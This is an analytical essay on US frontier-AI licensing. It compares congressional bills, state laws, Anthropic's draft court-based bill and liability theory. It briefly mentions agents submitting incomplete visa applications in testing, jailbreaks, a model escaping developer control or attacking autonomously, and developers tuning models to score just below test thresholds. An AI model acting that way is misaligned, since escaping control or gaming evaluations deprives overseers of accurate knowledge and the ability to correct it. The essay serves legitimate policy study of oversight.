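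On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat" and that the force was considering requiring companies to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). In one of the incidents he had in mind, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

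The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
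- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the accord.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline, that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls should cover. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

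The arrangement also has each company hire its own auditor, which was the main weakness in the French breast implant case and in the old pollution audits in Gujarat. The reported terms don't cover what the auditors may see, what standard they should apply, or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings. The board committee helps because directors can demand records that an outsider can't, but they owe their duties to the company and will depend on the same auditor.

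### Is this licensing?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded within days of the Fable order that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. It called this the worst version of a licensing system, because officials had acted after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that a call from another company reached officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Fable 5, but doubts that a similar call about it would have led to a similar order.

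The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse. It argues that without public rules, an administration could secretly name one party's national committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other's. The administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and the Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

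Suspicion of the Fable order was understandable because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Her ruling concerned a different department and decision, so it doesn't show why Lutnick acted. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence that the order wasn't purely a vendetta, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government. But because the order stated no reasons, people had little evidence of its motive beyond the government's history with Anthropic.

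The administration maintains that review is voluntary and that the export controls dealt with a separate threat to national security. Kessler told Congress that the government independently assesses frontier models, and that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Clayton has called super intelligence a national security issue and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

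The administration is mostly right on the narrow legal question of whether the Fable order breaks the executive order's promise not to create licensing. That promise covers only one section of the executive order, which elsewhere preserves departments' existing powers, and the Commerce Department relied on export law. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the Fable order a stark contradiction of the promise. Mayer Brown has doubts about the department's authority under export law, but accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

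The word "voluntary" is harder to defend. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Anthropic needed a licence from 12 to 30 June. OpenAI never needed one, but it received its request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. I'd call this a licensing power that the government holds in reserve and uses on some companies, rather than a licensing system. The government could use it on any company next, and companies have no rules they can read.

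Sexton and the Center for American Progress both want the government to keep the power to block a dangerous model. Sexton wants mandatory vetting, and the Center wants a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the order, but it too asked for a statutory process. Several 2026 bills would provide one.

### What has to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep some of this classified. The NSA has the same reason as China's internet regulator to keep its test questions secret. A detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers until the developer had fixed it. Officials may also know from intelligence sources which foreign agencies are trying to obtain a model, and revealing this would endanger those sources. Sexton wants vetting to be as transparent as practicable, but also wants the reviewers to consult agencies that hold classified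 information.

Publishing even the threshold is risky, because a developer could tune its model to score just below it. The risk is smaller if the questions stay secret, because the developer then has to reduce the model's ability itself, not just its score on a known test.

But most of the information missing in June would have been almost useless to an attacker. Anthropic and its customers didn't know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, who would decide, how long the decision would take, or what would restore access to the models. Even China publishes the pass marks for companies' self-assessments.

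After the order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a public scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. These criteria don't reveal how to carry out a jailbreak.

The Amazon technique shows why a scale also needs a rule for combining the scores. On Anthropic's account, the technique gave attackers nothing new and worked only narrowly, so it would score low on both counts. But it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it might score high for ease of use and for how easily others could find it. Anthropic's outline doesn't specify what total should lead a government to act. A public authority should decide that itself, because the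 scale would apply to the companies drafting it.

The authority could then publish a short decision for each model, stating which version it examined, who tested it, which criterion the model failed and what would change the result. It could describe the exploit in a classified annex and show it to developers' staff who hold security clearances. Anthropic says that in June the government at first gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which is a poor basis for fixing a fault or disputing that it exists.

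A licensing authority would still need enough testers to apply published criteria. With too few, it would continue to learn about jailbreaks from the developer's competitors. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year.

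## Proposed and enacted American laws: who would check, and how

No federal statute yet requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. In 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills that would require permission or give the government a defined power to stop a release. The bills differ mainly over whether the models should be tested by government staff or by government-licensed private firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

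None of the main bills has become law:

- Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.
- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. That month Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but she had not released its text by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
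- Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It is before two House committees.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

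### Who tests, and who can refuse

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR, SAFE and revised FRONTIER bills. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Of the three, only MONITOR is described as a full licensing system. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the testing. Schiff argues for compulsion because a company that spends time on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. According to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he told a technology summit in October that there was too much profit motive, and "too much of a collective action problem", for companies to police themselves.

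SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test each model before employees or customers used it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

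The FRONTIER bill is the least prescriptive. Companies could release models without approval, but the largest companies would have to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA do the testing. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

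The table uses the July version of FRONTIER. A dash marks a point that these accounts of a bill omit, though the bill itself may cover it.

| | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) | FRONTIER (July) | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | IVOs | Government evaluators | The developer, with IVOs assessing the largest companies | NSA |
| Access | — | Evaluators work inside the company | Unredacted records, systems and staff | The model, and details of its training, safety tests and planned release |
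| Who decides | The government approves each release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | The company, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The company must generally follow NSA recommendations |
| Standard | — | Government safety standards | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Review covers serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
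| Deadline | Release waits for approval | Testing comes before any use | Release doesn't wait; IVOs report at least every six months | 30 days, plus up to 30 more; if the government misses it, the company may release |
| Penalty for false statements | — | Civil penalties for violations in general | Up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | — |
| Whistleblower protection | — | — | None in the sponsor's summary | — |
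| Appeal | — | Sponsors promise "due process" | Hearing, then a federal court in Washington | — |

### How a licensed private checker would work

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer's duties depend on its size. Every developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases such a model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must hire an IVO.

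The annual auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the IVO checks whether those promises are good enough. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compares the IVO's work to a crash test. It defends an earlier June draft, under which government bodies and outside experts would have decided what risk was acceptable.

Under the July bill, protection is acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight.

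This standard allows more danger from a more profitable or useful model. Suppose Alder-4 would bring $50 billion in benefits if it is safe and do $1 trillion of damage if it isn't. Approval would make sense if the chance of disaster were below about 4.8% (50/1,050). If Alder persuaded the IVO that the benefits were $200 billion, the limit would rise to about 17%. Alder knows more than anyone else about its sales forecasts and has a reason to exaggerate them.

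To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that describes its tests and how it will keep them up to date. It can lose the licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a reason to report the problems it finds.

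Some of the bill's rules would fix weaknesses in earlier outside reviews. The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't veto it, as Anthropic could have done with two of METR's reviews. The IVO must describe any limits on its access, and its lead assessor must certify that the report omits nothing material. The government can order another assessment to reproduce the findings, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings.

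The developer still hires the IVO. The bill forbids a company to make the annual auditor's pay depend on the result, but it leaves most rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest for officials to write later. It doesn't require the random assignment or central payment used in Gujarat.

The bill also makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits if a model it assessed causes a catastrophe, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. French courts held TÜV liable for missing warning signs about breast implants, but a victim suing under this bill would have to prove far more than carelessness. There is a good argument for some immunity, because one successful claim after a catastrophe could bankrupt any testing firm, and few firms would enter the market facing that risk. But with lawsuits largely ruled out, victims would depend on the government to revoke bad licences.

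### Lies, signatures and whistleblowers

Under FRONTIER, a developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in its transparency report or "convey a false impression" about anything the report must cover. The ban on false impressions would help with omissions and with technically correct labels like the one Boeing gave MCAS.

After each IVO assessment, the developer must send the government its own report. The bill separately penalises material misrepresentations and omissions in that report, without requiring proof that the developer knew the statement was false. The rules on IVOs require access to records, systems and staff, but they have no equivalent ban on giving an IVO false information. A simple addition to the bill would make this an offence.

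Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter framework would make individuals more responsible by having executives certify under penalty of perjury. This resembles the Chinese rule that three named people must sign a company's self-assessment. But perjury requires a wilful falsehood, so an executive who believed a false test result would not be guilty. Similarly, Boeing's chief project engineer approved the new MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor. A signature is more useful if the person signing also has to describe what they did to check the claim.

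Employees may know about a false result long before an outside tester does. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER had a section on whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). FRONTIER would set up a confidential channel for developers and the public to report serious safety incidents, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no protection against dismissal for employees who use it. Obernolte has proposed whistleblower protection in a separate bill, but Congress could pass FRONTIER without passing that bill.

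### One false result under three bills

Suppose Alder's testers put 1,000 questions about making biological weapons to Alder-4, and it gives dangerous answers to 80. A manager relabels 70 of those answers as harmless, so Alder reports a failure rate of 1% instead of 8%.

Under MONITOR, Alder would need approval before release, so an IVO could catch the false figure before any customer used the model. The IVO would have to do its own testing, because the reported figures would look consistent and an IVO that only read the application would probably recommend approval. If it asked 100 new questions of the same kind, it would have about a 96% chance of getting at least four dangerous answers. If the true rate were 1%, that chance would be only about 2%, so four dangerous answers would be a good reason to demand Alder's original transcripts.

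SAFE's evaluators could catch the false result earlier, because they would test Alder-4 before Alder's own employees used it. Evaluators who worked at Alder might also see the 80 dangerous answers before the manager relabelled them. But if they worked alongside the developers every day, they might come to trust them too much. TÜV's auditors grew closer to PIP over the years even though they visited only occasionally. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

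Under FRONTIER, Alder could publish the 1% figure and release the model the same day. If Alder were large enough to need an IVO, the IVO could demand the original transcripts and talk to the testers, but its next report might be six months away. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. If it had already accepted the false figure in an earlier report, it would have seven days to correct that finding after deciding it was no longer valid.

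Alder could be fined up to about $180 million if a false report stayed up for six months and a court counted each day as a separate violation. Six months is a long time for a model that runs on Alder's own computers, and much too long if Alder has published the weights.

If Alder uses the model only inside the company, MONITOR's approval rule would not by itself require a check, because it applies to releases. SAFE's evaluators would test the model before employees used it. FRONTIER's IVOs must also consider internal use, and large developers must send the government a summary of its risks, normally every three months.

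The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill that followed the attack on Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. Its main gap is internal use. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

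FRONTIER's emergency power would cover a model used internally. The Commerce Secretary could impose a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for up to 90 days, and could renew the final order only with new findings. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

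Anthropic got none of this when the department blocked Fable 5 in June. FRONTIER would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls and claim a different reason, so a final version should make clear whether that is allowed.

### When the government misses its deadline

The American AI Security Act includes a form of deemed approval. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but if the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could release the model without it. American drug law worked in a similar way until 1962.

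The rule protects developers from officials who delay or can't decide. It also gives Congress a reason to fund the reviewers properly, because an overloaded agency could miss many of its deadlines.

Reviews would be needed for substantial modifications as well as new models. Suppose six developers each make one substantial modification a month, or 72 a year in total, and the NSA has enough staff for 24 reviews a year. Developers could then release two thirds of the modified models without a completed review and without breaking any rules. A company that expected an unfavourable review would benefit from submitting its model when the agency was busiest.

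The 60-day clock also has to start at the right time. If it starts when Alder submits an incomplete file, Alder can use up the time by answering questions slowly. If it starts only when the NSA is satisfied with the file, the agency can delay a review indefinitely by asking for more information. A fairer rule would start the clock once the file contains every item on a published list, and pause it while the agency waits for Alder's answers.

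Deemed approval is easiest to defend when officials can undo a mistake. If an authority missed the deadline for a minor update, it could let the developer offer the update through the developer's own servers, while keeping the power to withdraw it. Releasing the weights should require an actual decision, because officials can't undo the release.

### State laws on false statements

Several states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

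SB 53 is stricter than FRONTIER in that a developer that repeated a false figure without any reasonable basis could break the law even if nobody could prove it knew the figure was false. FRONTIER's ban covers only statements in a transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. As introduced, FRONTIER would have prevented states from imposing their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Her November revision would keep state laws that give more protection.

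New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds a way to discover false statements by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. These audits check compliance, so they are better at finding a company that breaks its own rules than one whose rules are too weak.

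Two other California measures cover the people and organizations that do the checking. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers can choose to use under the voluntary state schemes. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. The register makes it easier to find out who approved a misleading claim, but it doesn't show whether a claim is true.

California may soon go further. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that the state be able to order the emergency shutdown of a model and put major developers under continuous review by independent evaluators. Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December. His best argument for acting in California is that its governor and legislature broadly agree, while a federal bill has to survive a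 presidential veto. Companies could challenge a state law in court, but they would struggle to move all their researchers out of California within a few months.

### One agency, an industry body or several checkers

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline for legislation published on 30 November by Dario Amodei, who wants an aviation-style agency for AI. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it found unsafe. Outside evaluators would work in the companies with "employee-like access". Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

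Some critics think this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian governments might then build such systems first. A licensing authority wouldn't settle that disagreement. Congress would still need to decide whether the authority must always refuse some systems.

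Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund and which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of a federal agency. Such a body could update its tests without waiting for Congress. It could also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, which would help with the shortage of expertise that the FAA faced when it certified the 737 MAX.

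The companies could control the body by controlling its money. A law could reduce this risk by making the fees compulsory and setting them by formula, so that no company could cut its payment after a bad result. Who appointed the body's leaders and whether the government could overrule them would matter even more. An industry body might be well suited to writing standard tests, but if it also decided which models could go on sale, companies would have a say in whether their competitors could launch.

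Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, opposes having a single licensing body. He argues that it would concentrate power and that no one body could cover a technology with so many uses. The government's treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 makes his concern about concentrated power easy to understand.

Published standards, written reasons and court review would make abuse harder but wouldn't remove the power itself. Licensing several IVOs would divide the work of testing and let a developer seek a second opinion. But if the developer could choose whichever opinion it preferred, competition between IVOs would reward leniency. Whoever licensed the IVOs would also still have a lot of power over them.

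Ball's second concern is strong against an agency that tried to judge every use of AI, because an agency with enough expertise in medicine, lending, schools and weapons would duplicate much of the existing government. The concern is weaker against an agency that checked only a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and left loan decisions to banking regulators. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk is roughly this narrow.

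### Would licensing protect the biggest companies?

Critics of licensing also argue that it protects the companies that already lead the market, which can afford lawyers and test teams and know the officials who write the rules. If an application costs $20 million to prepare, that is 0.2% of a $10 billion development budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Leading companies may also welcome a delay that keeps a cheaper competitor off the market. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious when they ask for regulation, as Amodei and Sam Altman have done.

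Their motives don't determine whether the rules would help them. Amodei's waiting period would initially restrict the companies with the most powerful models and could give smaller competitors time to catch up. Embedded evaluators would see the leading companies' secrets and might delay their launches. If the rules burden the leaders most, their support is weak evidence of a plan to keep others out.

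Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as FRONTIER does by requiring IVOs only for developers with very large revenues and budgets. This addresses much of the objection about costs, but a company that spent $9 billion on AI over three years could still release a very capable model without an IVO examining it. The July bill lets officials raise the financial and computing thresholds but not lower them, so more of these models could go unexamined as training becomes cheaper. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants every frontier developer to be audited, according to AP.

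A better law would base the duty to undergo testing on what a model can do, and the fee on what the company can afford. A small developer with a dangerous model would then face the same tests as Google but pay less for them. Someone would still have to run a cheap first test to find out which models were dangerous, and the developer shouldn't be the only one to run it.

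## How a licensing authority differs from a court

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge to order it. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the developer would need government approval before releasing the model. Either system could keep Alder-4 off the market, but when the evidence is unclear, a developer could usually release its model under the draft bill and not under a licensing law.

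In a lawsuit, a judge decides on evidence that both sides can challenge, and normally publishes the reasons. Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer that process. In June the department forced two of its models offline with what Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called a "standardless" letter based on contested technical facts. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the administration to demand its reasons. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government had shown it could stop a frontier model, but had no clear answer about who should decide, what evidence should trigger a decision, or how the public would know it was justified.

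### Anthropic's draft bill

The department could ask a court to block a model's release or use only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and the expected harm was catastrophic, which FRONTIER defines as over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) points out that these conditions exclude other harms, such as AI-powered fraud.

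Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only a federal judge in Washington, D.C. could halt a model under the bill. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Most judges would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left it out deliberately.

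Calvin also says that the department would have to explain why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's criticism in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, alongside a milder one from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute. Bullock calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weak emergency power, because a president who disliked an AI company could abuse a strong one.

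Anthropic's own framework from June was more flexible, listing enforcement through the courts as one option among several (Anthropic, 2026). It suggested that an agency could issue an emergency order that took effect immediately but lapsed unless a court upheld it within a set period. Under another option, the agency could seek to block further releases because a developer had skipped an evaluation or given its evaluator too little time or access. The agency could prove these failures much more easily than an imminent catastrophe.

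The draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states are already asking for such an order in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which seeks to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* mentions the lawsuit and reprints a reply to the critics from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws. He defended the court route because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, but he agreed that the government shouldn't face a standard so high that it never uses the power.

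### One doubtful claim, two routes

Suppose Alder claims that Alder-4 can't shut down a regional power grid unless an expert helps it. In three weeks of testing, an outside evaluator gets the model through nine of the ten steps of a simulated attack before time runs out. Alder replies that the tenth step is the hard one. The evaluator thinks the model would have completed that step with another month of testing, but neither Alder nor the evaluator knows.

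| | Court, under Anthropic's draft | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The Commerce Department | Alder |
| Who must prove the case | The department | Alder |
| What they must prove | An imminent risk of catastrophe | That the model meets the safety requirements |
| Who gathers evidence | Mainly the two sides | Alder, then the authority's own staff |
| How outsiders take part | With the judge's permission | By comment or hearing, if the statute allows it |
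| Speed | Hours or days for a temporary order, often months for a full case | Usually weeks or months, before release |
| Reasons | Usually a public opinion | Whatever the law requires |
| Reopening the decision | Appeal, or a new case on new facts | The authority can change or revoke the licence |

If nobody can settle the question, whoever has the burden of proof loses. In this example, the court would probably leave Alder-4 on the market and the authority would keep it off, even though both have the same evaluator's report and face the same uncertainty.

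The standard of proof adds to the difference between a court and a licensing authority. American judges in civil cases normally ask which side's account is more likely to be true. Suppose the department's experts think there is a 30% chance that Alder-4 could carry out the attack. If the judge asked whether the model was more likely than not to have this ability, the department would lose. A judge might instead accept a 30% chance as a "risk" under the bill, but Alder's lawyers would have a good argument against that reading because the bill also uses the word "imminent". A licensing authority that thought the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit should refuse to certify the model if the chance of danger was above 1%.

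A court is better than most licensing authorities at testing whether a person is telling the truth, because lawyers can question Alder's employees under oath, demand their emails and confront them with contradictions. But the department needs evidence before it can file a convincing case, and Mowshowitz notes that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source inside the company. The draft doesn't require evaluators to be licensed, and they could certify their own qualifications. An authority with its own testers could run the simulation for another month and find out whether Alder-4 completes the tenth step.

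The power companies that would suffer the attack aren't parties to a lawsuit between the department and Alder. They could ask the judge for permission to join or submit a brief, if they knew about the case in time. A licensing statute can require the authority to invite their comments before it decides. The statute would also have to limit comments, since Alder's competitors would have a reason to file hundreds of pages of objections and delay the launch.

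Under licensing, a slow decision costs Alder money, whereas in the court case it leaves the public exposed unless the judge grants a temporary order. Cimino compares the proposed route to existing emergency powers over workplace dangers and chemicals. Under American workplace safety law, the government can ask a court for an order without notifying the employer, but an order granted this way lasts at most five days. That would be enough time to switch off Alder-4 but probably not to test it.

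Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how long a full case can take and how much its result can depend on the court. Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company six months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that an appeals court upheld a separate designation, which still lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

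Judges usually explain their decisions, whichever way they rule. A federal agency generally has to give at least brief grounds when it denies an application, but no general rule requires it to explain an approval. A licensing statute should require reasons for both, because the people who would be harmed by a bad approval also need to know the reasons for it.

If the department lost in court and somebody then got Alder-4 to complete the attack, the department would have to bring a new case based on the new evidence. A licensing authority could suspend the licence the same day. The draft would also make it harder to improve the rules in general. Hashim reports that it never lets the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to change the law each time. LawAI instead recommends that a designated body with the information and expertise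 to update AI rules review them periodically.

### Why not wait for the harm?

The court order in Anthropic's draft is unusual because it comes before any harm. Courts more often act afterwards, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared this kind of liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four factors that determine which works better:

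- **Knowledge.** If companies know more about their risks than the regulator does, liability is better, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
- **Ability to pay.** A company has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than everything it owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Liability deters less when victims can't tell who harmed them, or when the harm appears years later.
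- **Administrative costs.** A liability system mostly spends money after accidents, while a regulator has to check companies that would never have caused any.

Frontier developers usually know more than officials about their own models, which favours liability over licensing. The cost of checking is a weaker objection to licensing, since there are so few frontier developers. The best argument for checking systems before they cause harm is probably that developers may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards. Suppose a developer called Alder is worth $20 billion, and its model Alder-4 has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but Alder can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $200 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but save Alder at most $100 million,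 so the fear of being sued wouldn't persuade Alder to buy it.

Shavell thought it often best to use both regulation and liability, because regulators make mistakes. He also warned against automatically excusing a company because it had followed the rules. If a licence protected Alder from every lawsuit, Alder would have no financial reason to fix a danger that the authority had missed.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that agencies regulating AI can hire specialists, investigate a whole industry and act before anyone is hurt. Courts are good at working out what happened in one accident and who was responsible, but they have to wait for somebody to sue, and the cases that reach them may not raise the most important problems. Scherer also saw weaknesses in agencies, especially the difficulty of finding AI experts and the risk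 that the industry would influence its regulator.

He proposed combining the two through certification. An agency would test AI systems, and the maker of a certified system would generally be liable for harm only if someone proved that the company had been careless. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would have to pay for any harm even if they had been careful. This would give most companies a reason to submit their systems for testing. It would work less well for the dangers that frontier licensing is meant to prevent, because if a catastrophe would bankrupt a company under either rule, the company gains little from the more lenient one.

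### Who acts on a lie to the agency?

Once an agency has approved a product, injured people may discover that the manufacturer lied to get the approval. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court heard a case about screws that surgeons had implanted in patients' spines. The FDA had twice refused to clear the screws for that use. The manufacturer, advised by a consulting company called Buckman, then split the device into parts and got clearance to use them in arm and leg bones. Injured patients sued Buckman, arguing that the FDA would not have cleared the screws if it had known what they were for.

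The court ruled that the patients couldn't sue under state law for fraud on the FDA. It reasoned that policing such fraud was the agency's job, and that the agency needed to be free to choose how to respond. The court also worried that companies afraid of such lawsuits would send the FDA large numbers of documents it didn't want.

Under this rule, if an agency lacks the staff to pursue a lie, there may be nobody else who can pursue it for the victims. (The whistleblower's case against Ranbaxy used a federal law that lets private people sue over fraud that costs the government money.) Justice John Paul Stevens suggested in *Buckman* that the case would have been different if the FDA itself had already found the fraud and acted to take the screws off the market. Congress could write an exception into an AI licensing statute that lets victims sue once the authority has found fraud, so juries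 would not have to guess what the authority would have done.

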